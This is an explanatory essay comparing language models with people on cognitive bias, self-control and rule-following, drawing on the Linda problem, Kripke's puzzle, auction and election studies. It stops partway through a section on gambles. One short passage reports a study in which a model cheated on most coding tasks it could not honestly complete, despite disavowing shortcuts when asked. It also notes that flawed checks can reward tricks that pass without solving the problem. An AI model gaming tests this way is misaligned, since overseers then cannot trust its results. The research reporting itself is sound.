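# Do language models differ in kind from people in self-control, rule-following and cognitive bias?

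## Cognitive bias, self-control and rules in people and in language models

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. People now use these systems to screen job applicants, give medical advice and help with legal decisions. Humans doing such work are known to misjudge probabilities, give in to temptation and bend rules for people they feel sorry for. Psychologists study these failings in research on cognitive bias and self-control, and researchers disagree about how far language models share them.

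The optimistic view, in its strongest form, is that a model has no body that tires or goes hungry and owns nothing it could fear to lose. If human judgement goes wrong because of fatigue, hunger and fear of loss, then a model should reason without many of the human biases and apply a rule to the thousandth case exactly as it did to the first.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a version of this argument at a 2017 conference on the economics of AI, before today's language models existed. Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, held that the main characteristic of people is that they are noisy, meaning that their answers to the same question vary unsystematically. His evidence came from studies in which clinicians made a large number of predictions and researchers fitted a simple equation to predict each clinician's judgements, not the outcomes.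 The equation still predicted the outcomes better than the clinician did. It left out the clinician's noise, though it presumably kept any biases. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, go further and say that algorithms are often free of cognitive biases as well as noise, though they mean algorithms in general. The legal scholar Eric Posner has tested language models in particular, and his April 2026 lecture is the subject of the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In one of his experiments, human judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the governing rules with complete consistency.

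However, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models have acquired human biases, often in exaggerated form. Models also may not follow rules reliably. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) found that a model that never endorsed a shortcut when asked about it then cheated in 86% of the coding tasks it could not complete honestly.

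### Cognitive bias and the Linda problem

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard, such as probability theory or consistent preference. Unlike noise, biased errors lean in one direction, so averaging many answers does not remove them.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) give the classic example in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When they asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second.

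That answer breaks the conjunction rule of probability theory:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if five out of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five of the hundred can be feminist bank tellers. People may reasonably disagree about how likely Linda is to be a bank teller, but she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller. The experimenters could therefore call the opposite ranking wrong without knowing anything more about Linda.

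Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their answer correct, by rewording the option as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate fell, but 57% still made the error. Critics, including Gerd Gigerenzer, have also objected that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, so the students may have answered a sensible question that the experimenters did not intend. When Tversky and Kahneman dropped the word and offered a bet that could win $10, 56% still picked the worse bet. Training helped more. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating version of the question. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found that mild incentives lowered the rate well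 below the original one, and that it fell dramatically when people could consult each other. The effect is real, but its size depends on wording, training and effort, so anyone comparing people with a model has to specify which people, and under what conditions.

One of psychologists' two main explanations for such errors is that people take shortcuts. People have limited time and memory, so they seldom list all the possibilities and add up their probabilities. Instead they rely on heuristics, which *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a study of cognitive bias in 45 language models, describes as mental shortcuts that simplify complex decisions. In Linda's case, people judge probability by resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman asked a separate group of 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of various groups, and 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist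 bank teller" above "bank teller". Average rankings of resemblance and probability were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). Adding a detail that fits Linda makes a description more like her, but it can never make the description more probable.

The other explanation is motivation. People lean towards conclusions that suit them, and they favour their own group and their own work. Many psychologists also hold that people are loss averse, meaning they give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, but how much more is disputed. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 150 studies in which losses weighed 1.96 times as much as gains. It also cites a reanalysis of the same data, co-written by Yechiam, which put the figure at 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size.

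A system with no motives could still make errors by using short cuts to get from a question to an answer. Nothing suggests that the students who misjudged Linda were hungry or afraid, and they gained nothing by being wrong. The optimistic view relies mostly on the absence of fear and self-interest, which should remove errors that come from those motives but not necessarily errors like the students'.

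### Self-control

A person can judge a situation correctly and still act badly in it. *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age* gives the example of a smoker, for whom quitting means discomfort now and healthier lungs later. A smoker may know this and still light up. Self-control is acting on a standing aim or standard when a competing response is available, and this smoker has the aim but acts on the competing response. Philosophers call it akrasia when someone acts against their own judgement of what it is best to do.

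Researchers often measure self-control by testing inhibition or resistance to temptation. In inhibition tasks, people must withhold a habitual or prompted response and give the one the task requires. In the Stroop task, for example, the word "red" appears in blue ink and the right answer is "blue". To test resistance to temptation, researchers put a forbidden or unwise gain within reach, such as an answer key left on the desk during an exam, and record whether the person takes it.

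The remaining measure is delay of reward. In questionnaire form it yields a number. Ozer and Nti describe the Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which offers 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. From the answers researchers estimate k, the rate at which a reward loses value as it moves into the future. In the standard hyperbolic formula, a reward of amount A after a delay of D days has the present value

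V = A / (1 + kD)

Someone who takes $11 today over $30 in a week must have a discount rate, k, above roughly 0.25 per day, which is very steep. Taking $54 today over $55 in 117 days requires only a k above 0.00016 per day, and almost anyone would make that choice.

In the marshmallow test, the famous version for children, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Walter Mischel and colleagues began these experiments at a Stanford nursery school in the late 1960s. Follow-ups of the same children, which *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification* reviews, linked waiting time to school test scores, drug use and body weight. *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Barragan-Jason, Atance and colleagues, 2019) reports that a larger study by Watts and colleagues found weaker correlations, which disappeared after controls for early social environment and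 demographic characteristics. It is also unclear what the test measures. Ozer and Nti point to an experiment by Kidd and colleagues in which children waited longer partly because they trusted the experimenter to keep the promise, so eating the marshmallow may be the right choice for a child who has learned that adults break promises.

According to *Better Working Memory and Motor Inhibition in Children Who Delayed Gratification*, developmental psychologists often class waiting for a treat as a "hot" skill, because it involves managing emotion, and contrast it with "cool" skills used on emotionally neutral tasks. Nobody has shown that a language model has emotions to manage. Ozer and Nti therefore speak of functional self-control, meaning behaviour that matches the human pattern on the same measures, with no claim about inner experience. Here, "self-control" has only that behavioural sense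 when applied to a model. A model that feels no hunger or temptation can still fail at self-control in this sense, because a competing response can still be available and prevail.

### How a model comes to have rules

A language model gets its rules in layers, mostly through training, whereas programmers write the rules of tax software line by line.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual continuation more probable. The model learns grammar, arithmetic and patterns of legal argument as regularities in text, along with the bad reasoning and excuses that people write. The choice of text affects what it learns. Posner observes in his University of Chicago Law School lecture that models learn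 the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, but not the motives and institutional pressures behind the decisions.

Post-training comes next and includes instruction tuning and preference training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on sample requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative responses, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Much of a model's tendency to refuse requests, which means declining them because of a trained or stated rule, comes from these stages. Marin-Llobet and colleagues see a weakness in training on human preferences, because the people who supply them have implicit biases themselves. They think this training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association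 in place to drive its decisions.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on problems that a program can check, such as calculations or code with tests. Attempts that pass the check become more likely in future. Passing usually means the model did what the developers wanted, but a flawed check can also reward a trick that passes without solving the problem.

Models receive other rules as text after training. An operator, such as a bank running a customer-service assistant, can give the model standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's messages. The operator can change these rules in a minute without changing the model's weights. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, so they can state a rule and check a draft answer against it, somewhat as a student might catch the Linda error by drawing two circles on paper.

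Even with all of this fixed, the same model can answer the same question differently. At each step it assigns every possible next token a score z, and a setting called the sampling temperature, T, governs how the scores turn into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j

The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model gives "yes" a 70% chance and "no" 30% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16, and at 2 about 60 to 40. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks "yes" almost every time.

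This complicates Kahneman's argument about algorithms. "You present them the same problem twice, and you get the same output," he said, in remarks that MIT Sloan reported. That is true of an equation, but it holds for a language model only near temperature zero, and even there a change of wording may change the answer. Yechiam and Tarabeih used the variation between runs in their experiment, running 100 separate sessions per model in each condition at a temperature of 0.7 and treating each session as a participant. All hundred sessions sample from a single set of weights, so the spread among them is a poor substitute for the differences among a hundred people. Lowering the temperature reduces this spread but does not remove bias, because a model that favours the feminist bank teller will favour her on every run near temperature zero.

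### Three claims that people run together

The optimistic view contains three separate claims: models have fewer biases than people, they follow rules more consistently, and the differences between models and people are in kind, not just in degree.

Evidence about cognitive bias, self-control or rule-following is often wrongly taken as evidence about another of the three. A bias is an error, and showing that a model lacks it means comparing the model's answers with the correct standard and finding no systematic departure. Rule-following is an achievement that requires behaviour to fit a rule because of the rule, and to change when the rule changes. A forecaster who judges probabilities very well may ignore every deadline and expense policy, and a clerk who applies the policy to the letter may still get the Linda problem wrong. The two can overlap. Tversky and Kahneman found that untrained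 students generally accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract but did not treat it as decisive when Linda's description suggested a different answer, which looks a lot like a failure to follow a rule. Still, a model that gets the Linda problem right has shown only that it handles this kind of problem. Separate evidence is needed to show whether it would keep to an operator's instruction under pressure or resist a jailbreak (an input made to get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse for safety reasons).

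The same behaviour can count in a model's favour on one claim and against it on another. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while professional judges showed the opposite pattern. The model was less biased than the judges if the standard is the law as written. But if a judge's job includes seeing when the law as written would do an injustice, the lack of response to sympathy may be a defect called rule rigidity, which means applying the wording of a rule where its purpose or common sense calls for an exception.

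Students had also taken part in the experiment, and they decided much as GPT-4o did. The wide gap between the model and the judges is therefore not enough to establish a difference in kind between language models and people.

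## What would count as a difference in kind

A difference of degree between language models and people may disappear if a study tests a different group of people or gives the same group more training. A difference in kind should remain after such changes, because it is a difference in what produces the behaviour. Five tests help to distinguish the two.

The simplest test is whether either people or models show an effect that the other lacks. In Posner and Saran's study, the judges responded to sympathy and GPT-4o did not, but the students decided much as the model did. The absence of an effect is stronger evidence of a difference in kind when it holds across many groups of people and many versions of the task.

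Researchers can also test whether people and models respond to the same changes in the same direction. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had GPT-4o and two versions of Claude act as sellers in simulated auctions, and compared them with people who had done the same task. The seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price at which the item will sell, before seeing any bids. As the number of bidders rose from one to four, people and models both raised the reserve. Beyond four, people kept raising it, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models levelled off between 20 and 26, a difference that a study with at most four bidders would have missed.

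A more demanding test compares errors item by item. Suppose a person and a model each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will share about four by chance (20% of 20). If they share 18, something about those questions probably causes both to err. Feng and colleagues cite work by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which models got bias problems wrong in ways that differ from human biases.

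The fourth test is whether the cause is the same, because even identical errors can have different causes. A student may pick the feminist bank teller because she resembles Linda. A model might pick her because the longer option was usually right in the multiple-choice questions it trained on. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by lengthening the option with a detail that does not fit Linda. The student should then stop making the error, while the model should keep making it.

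The last test is whether the same remedy works for people and models. People make the conjunction error much less often when they can consult each other. Copies of one model share the same weights, so consultation may help them little. If a remedy works for people and fails for models, the cause probably differs. Success in both is weaker evidence of a shared cause, because one remedy can work on problems with different causes.

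### Why a shared direction proves little

Most comparisons check only whether an effect goes in the same direction in models as in people, because that is easy to measure. Feng and colleagues cite a replication by Cui and colleagues of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects. That is a lot of agreement, but an effect can usually go only up or down, so a guess about direction is right half the time. A model's training data also contains a great deal of writing about how people behave, including published accounts of experiments, so the model could reproduce the direction of a human effect without sharing the human cause.

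Some rough numbers show how little a match should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model with the human mechanism would move in the human direction 95% of the time, and a model that had only absorbed patterns from human writing would do so 80% of the time. Someone who starts out undecided between the two and then sees a match should believe in the shared mechanism with probability

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

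A mismatch would be more informative, because it would lower that probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20. The same errors on particular items, or effects of matching size, would also be stronger evidence, since a different mechanism is much less likely to produce them by chance.

### Consistency and bias

The optimistic view leans heavily on the consistency of models, but a consistent answer can be consistently wrong. Statisticians often score a set of estimates by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value. It splits into two parts:

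mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth, and variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures the noise. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the true value is 100. If people's estimates average 110 with a standard deviation of 20, their error is 100 + 400 = 500. If a model's estimates average 120 with a standard deviation of 2, its error is 400 + 4 = 404. The model is more biased, but its error on a single estimate is lower because it is less noisy. Averaging a hundred independent estimates divides the variance by a hundred, which reduces the people's error to 104 and leaves the model's just above 400.

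The auctions come close to this invented case. Feng and colleagues created 40 simulated sellers from each model, gave each the demographic profile of a real participant, and ran 60 rounds. The standard deviation of the reserve price was 23 for people and between 8 and 12 for the models. Some people set it at 100, while no model set it above 80. Yet profits were similar, at about 33 a round for people and 33 to 35 for the models. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of this research, says models often match human accuracy but not human noise.

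Similar profits do not mean that the models had found the right price. An unsold item earned the seller nothing, and in such an auction the most profitable reserve price r satisfies

1 − F(r) = r × f(r)

where F(r) is the chance that a given bidder values the item at r or less, and f(r) is the rate at which that chance rises with r. The number of bidders does not appear in the equation, so people and models were both wrong to let it sway them. Feng and colleagues describe two distributions of bidders' valuations, and the equation gives a best price of about 42 for one and 63 for the other. People averaged 27 and the models between 16 and 23. Everyone asked too little on average, and the steadier party was further off. The models still earned slightly more because a low reserve costs little when several bidders push up the price, whereas an extreme reserve loses the sale.

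In a second task, the sellers had to decide how many newspapers to order before they knew the demand. The models consistently ordered close to the best quantity, while people's orders varied widely. When Feng and colleagues showed the models the first 30 rounds of a person's auction record and told them to copy the pattern, the models' prices varied more than before, but still less than people's. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and in both tasks they gave one number at a time.

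Models are much less steady on longer tasks. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a model's error that comes from variance. In the invented example, that share would be 80% for the people and 1% for the model. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge and real software bugs, sampling at least 30 answers per question. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

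To test whether that pattern arose only because hard questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each science question at the median length. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. Larger models didn't reliably reduce this share. Among the Qwen3 models, it fell with size on easy questions but held steady or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging the answers of several o4-mini runs reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs and left bias unchanged, as the arithmetic predicts. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

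Hägele and colleagues' results show that language models are not always as steady as they were in the auctions. They do not show that models are noisier than people, because the study did not give people the same tasks.

### Fitting a rule and following it

Behaviour can fit a rule without the rule influencing it. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, describes rule-following as a cluster of cases in which people seem both guided and constrained by something general. Someone whose old van cannot exceed 30 miles an hour will never break a 30 limit, but they aren't following it, because only the engine constrains them. If the limit drops to 20, they will carry on at 30.

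The philosopher Saul Kripke made the distinction much harder to draw in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

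x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Both 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are 50, and the two functions also agree on every other sum this person has done, so all their past answers fit both. But 68 quus 57 is 5, because 68 is not below 57. If they had meant quus all along, 5 would be the answer consistent with their past use of "plus". The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and asks what fact about the person made their word "plus" mean addition.

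They might answer that they learned a general method, such as adding each column and carrying. But the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the method in the same way as the word "plus". They might say instead that they are disposed to answer 125. But nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to take in, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for such numbers. Knowing what someone is disposed to say also doesn't establish what they ought to say under the rule. Kripke endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he found in Wittgenstein, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.

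Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the puzzle to language models, with training data in place of past sums. They take Kripke's own solution to be that an answer counts as correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. They contrast a person, whom other speakers keep correcting, with a model under test, which is checked only against a fixed list of answers. This contrast seems weaker outside the test, since users object to wrong answers and developers retrain models. The sceptic's argument applies equally to people and models, so it cannot by itself establish a difference in kind.

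Some philosophers would reject the idea that rules produce behaviour. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes rules as models of consistencies that people observe in behaviour. Even on this view, an experimenter can test whether a person's or a model's answers depend on the rule they were given, by changing the rule or inspecting the steps that lead to the answers.

Barman and colleagues gave models pairs of numbers and an explicit procedure for adding them digit by digit, then checked the intermediate steps the models wrote out. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. The other 66 answers agreed with the rule even though the model had not followed it correctly. It presumably reached those answers another way, as a pupil might who is told to show a long method but does the sum in their head and fills in the working badly.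 With 35-digit numbers, it got only 39% of the sums right.

### Rules in invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, which changes the rule by using invented languages. A "stochastic parrot" is a model that only recombines surface patterns from its training text. If that view of language models were right, a model that produced strange text on request might only be echoing strange text in the prompt.

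To check, they compared three prompts. One asked for an ordinary English story. Another listed letter pairs that are rare in English but still asked for an ordinary story. The third presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, and the researchers counted what share of the letter pairs in each story came from the list. The medians, after they had removed extra text around the stories, were:

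| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs shown, ordinary story requested | Pairs to be used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Mere exposure to the pairs had a detectable effect in every model, so the models did echo the prompt a little. The instruction to use the pairs had a far larger effect, except in a Llama base model, which had only been pretrained. Zimmerman and colleagues could not reliably distinguish that model's attempts at the new language from the stories it wrote after mere exposure.

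In another task, models had to write a second, irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each main verb. When the researchers added that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, the paired verbs became less similar in every model. English text usually has related verbs near each other, so following this instruction meant going against habit.

The hardest tasks were translations between invented systems. In one, the endings for past, present and future swapped roles, so copying an ending would give the wrong tense. All five model set-ups came closer to the answer key than random strings did. A harder version used numbers and punctuation, and no character in the correct answer appeared in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median scores were 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

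These results meet the definition of rule-following better than a correct sum does, because the models' output changed with the instruction while the unusual text stayed the same. The rest of the wording was similar but not identical, which leaves some room for other explanations. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some models follow some new rules some of the time. Kripke's sceptic can still fit a deviant rule to their results, as to any finite set of outputs. The researchers also did not give people the same tasks, so we don't know whether people would fail in the same places.

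### The limits of comparing people with models

Even when people and models take the same test, the comparison can mislead. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, report that researchers usually count each fresh prompt to a model as an independent observation. But these observations, like Yechiam and Tarabeih's hundred sessions, all come from one model, so they cannot stand in for a sample of people. When Feng and colleagues repeated their experiment, the models' decisions correlated above 0.99 between repeats. Telling a model to answer as different people does not solve this. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that telling a model it is a man can shift its answers in the same direction as telling it that it is a woman.

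Famous test items cause a different problem, which is that a model may answer correctly because its training text included the solution. The Linda problem, for example, has been in print since 1983. Wang and colleagues warn that multiple-choice formats in particular may cause models to recall training text, but the Linda problem can't be posed without its answer options. New items are safer. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

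Text versions also leave out parts of the human experiment. A person doing the Stroop task has to respond quickly, and the delay in milliseconds is often the main result. A written version usually has no deadline, so a model that avoids the error has not faced the same difficulty. Experimenters also cannot pay a model, so a $10 bet on the Linda problem is a different experiment when a model takes it. They can tell the model to maximise imaginary earnings, but Wang and colleagues suspect that removing this instruction would change little.

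The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that a machine may have an ability but fail a test of it because of how the test is set up. Wang and colleagues found an example when they gave four models 25 budgeting decisions and checked whether the choices were consistent with one another. Small Llama and Qwen models were less consistent when all 25 questions came in one prompt than when they came one at a time, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek were not affected. Barman and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to turn 214 word problems into general formulas, and it got 191 right. It applied 181 of those formulas correctly to new numbers of ordinary size, but only 90 to far more awkward numbers. Because it had the right formula each time, an experimenter who looked only at the final answers would have underrated it.

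Some critics object to using words such as "bias" and "self-control" for a program, because these words come from the study of minds and may wrongly imply that the program has feelings and wishes. Wang and colleagues themselves say that models have no utility function of their own, meaning no built-in ranking of outcomes to pursue. The usual reply, which Ozer and Nti give for self-control, is that the words can describe behaviour alone. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, even though it has no wishes.

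That reply works well for bias, which can be identified from a set of answers and a standard to compare them with. For rule-following, the answers must also depend on the rule, but an experimenter can check that without deciding whether the model understands anything. Using the words in this behavioural sense limits what researchers can infer. If a model "gives in to temptation", for example, they cannot assume that what helps a tempted person will help the model, and they have to test the remedy separately.

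## Which human biases language models show and which they lack

Economists divide cognitive biases into errors of belief and errors of preference. Errors of belief are judgements about what is likely that violate probability theory, as in the Linda problem. Errors of preference are choices that depart from the usual standard of expected utility, which is to pick the option with the highest total value after weighting each possible outcome by its probability. As language models improved between 2022 and 2024, their beliefs moved closer to probability theory, but their preferences moved further from expected utility.

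Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found this by giving twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences, all drawn from classic experiments on people. They asked each model each question 100 times and sorted the answers into rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) and other. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the individual scores are out of date, and the trends across model generations and sizes are more useful.

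### Beliefs about what is likely

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so for eight questions, and Llama 3 70B for five. These four large models each answered a conjunction question correctly on all 100 attempts, and did equally well on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. Across the four families, the newer large models were about 41 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer a belief question rationally, and about 24 points more likely than the smaller ones. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found larger models more rational, using a much wider set of questionnaires and games on models including GPT-4o and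 Llama 2.

The remaining errors do not look like a milder version of the human pattern. Three of the ten questions tested sample size neglect, the failure to see that small samples vary more than large ones. For instance, a hospital with 15 births a day will have more days when over 60% of the babies are boys than a hospital with 45. GPT-4 always got two of the three right and the third wrong. Llama 3 70B always got that third question right and the second wrong. Because the errors depended on the particular question, it would be misleading to say that either model had this bias or lacked it.

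Bini and colleagues also borrowed a forecasting task, in which a model sees a chart of 40 past values and predicts later ones. Each value is a fraction, ρ, of the one before, plus a random shock:

x(t) = ρ × x(t−1) + shock

When ρ is 0, a high value today doesn't help predict tomorrow's. People forecast as though ρ were higher than it is, so they expect a high value to last. GPT-4o and two other smaller models made the same mistake. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were nearly right one step ahead, but made the same mistake as people five steps ahead. Telling these three models the form of the equation, but not the value of ρ, made their one-step forecasts worse. The same information had made no difference to people's forecasts, which is some evidence that the models' errors and people's errors have different causes.

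### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared a newer model with existing judgements that 553 Americans had made shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person gave 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, that he would win both Ohio and Missouri, or that he would win at least one of them. In November 2025 the researchers ran GPT-5 through the same questions 553 times, each time telling it to answer as someone with a particular participant's age, gender, education and home state.

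They counted conjunction errors and also disjunction errors, in which "A or B" gets a lower probability than one of its parts. An error is double if the combined event breaks the rule when compared with each part, as when someone rates "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri" as more likely than "Biden wins Ohio" and also more likely than "Biden wins Missouri". They also checked whether Biden's and Trump's chances in the same state added up to 100%.

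| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgements with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Disjunction judgements with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of conjunction errors that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Average distance from 100% when adding the two candidates' chances | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

Some of this gap is probably noise rather than bias. Suppose someone's settled view is that Biden has a 60% chance of winning Ohio and a 55% chance of winning both Ohio and Missouri, which is coherent. If each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second will still be higher than the first about 36% of the time. Imannezhad and colleagues accept that GPT-5 may do better partly because it avoids this kind of random variation.

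They nevertheless argue that GPT-5's errors differ from people's in structure as well as number. People who made more conjunction errors did not tend to make more disjunction errors (the correlation was 0.03). Across the GPT-5 runs the correlation was 0.97, which suggests that one mechanism produces both kinds of error. They compare this pattern to an early model of human judgement, based on the mathematics of quantum theory, in which single errors are possible but double errors are not. They also warn that the resemblance may be a by-product of GPT-5's low error rates.

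Simple arithmetic may explain the correlation. "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is false exactly when Biden wins both. Suppose a model gives Biden a 30% chance of winning Ohio and a 35% chance of winning both states, which is a conjunction error. If its probabilities for opposite events always add up to 100%, it must give Trump a 70% chance of winning Ohio but only a 65% chance of winning Ohio or Missouri, which is a disjunction error. Such a model will therefore make the two errors together, and at nearly the same rate.

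The test's setup made it easier for GPT-5 to give figures that added up to 100. The researchers let it see only its last seven answers, as a rough imitation of human memory, but the six single-state questions came first, so it could see Biden's figure for Ohio when giving Trump's and subtract it from 100. People also answered these six questions together in one block, but their totals still missed 100 by about 25 points.

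Knowing who won in 2020 does not explain the low error rates. The rates were even lower, at 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, when 100 of the simulated participants answered questions about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates.

### Whether models remember the answers

If models do well on famous problems only because they have seen the solutions, their accuracy should fall when someone rewrites the problems to look unfamiliar.

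In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight pairs of models. In each pair, one model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The models were recent when the paper appeared in June 2026 and included ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 standard exercises from a university textbook. It was 59% on 20 problems that the researchers had chosen or written because intuition gives the wrong answer, and the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84%. Models were nearly perfect on most of the well-known paradoxes in their original wording, but accuracy dropped by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the paradoxes without changing the mathematics.

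A disguised version of the Monty Hall problem shows how recall can go wrong. In the original, a contestant who wants a car picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with a goat behind it, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door, which hides the car two times in three. In the disguised version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, whose billionaire owner will pay to get it back. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens at random one of the other doors with a sheep behind it and finds the ordinary one.

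If the contestant first picked the valuable sheep, which has a chance of 1/3, the host had to show the ordinary one. If the contestant first picked the car, also a chance of 1/3, the host had two sheep to choose from and would show the ordinary one half the time, which gives 1/6. If the contestant first picked the ordinary sheep, the host could not have shown it. The chance that the contestant already has the valuable sheep is therefore

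(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", the famous solution to the original problem. A student who had memorised that solution might well do the same, so this particular error is not obviously inhuman.

Memory explains part of the models' accuracy. Familiar wording raises scores, so good results on the Linda problem itself deserve little weight. But the models kept most of their accuracy when the problems were disguised. The size of the drop is only a rough measure of memory's effect, because the disguise may also have made the problems harder, and Avena and colleagues found that strong models sometimes recognised the original problem anyway. Memory of published solutions also can't explain how GPT-5 handled an election that had not happened.

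Avena and colleagues mention in passing that the latest commercial models, when given the classic tests again, no longer made the bias errors reported in earlier studies. Those earlier studies disagreed. One found that GPT-3.5 showed several human biases, including anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number mentioned). Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), as summarised by Avena and colleagues, found that many of the models' wrong answers did not come from the bias being tested. A model might reason correctly but give the wrong answer, reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, or make an arithmetic mistake. Marking answers only as right or wrong would have counted some of these as human bias and others as sound judgement.

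### Choices between gambles

Kahneman and Tversky's paired lotteries from 1979 show most clearly how a preference can break the standard. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the certain $500 in the first and gamble in the second.

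The two choices are the same once the opening gift is included:

| | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $1,000 + $1,000 = $2,000, or $1,000 + $0 = $1,000, each with a 50% chance | $2,000 − $0 = $2,000, or $2,000 − $1,000 = $1,000, each with a 50% chance |
| Certain option | $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 | $2,000 − $500 = $1,500 |

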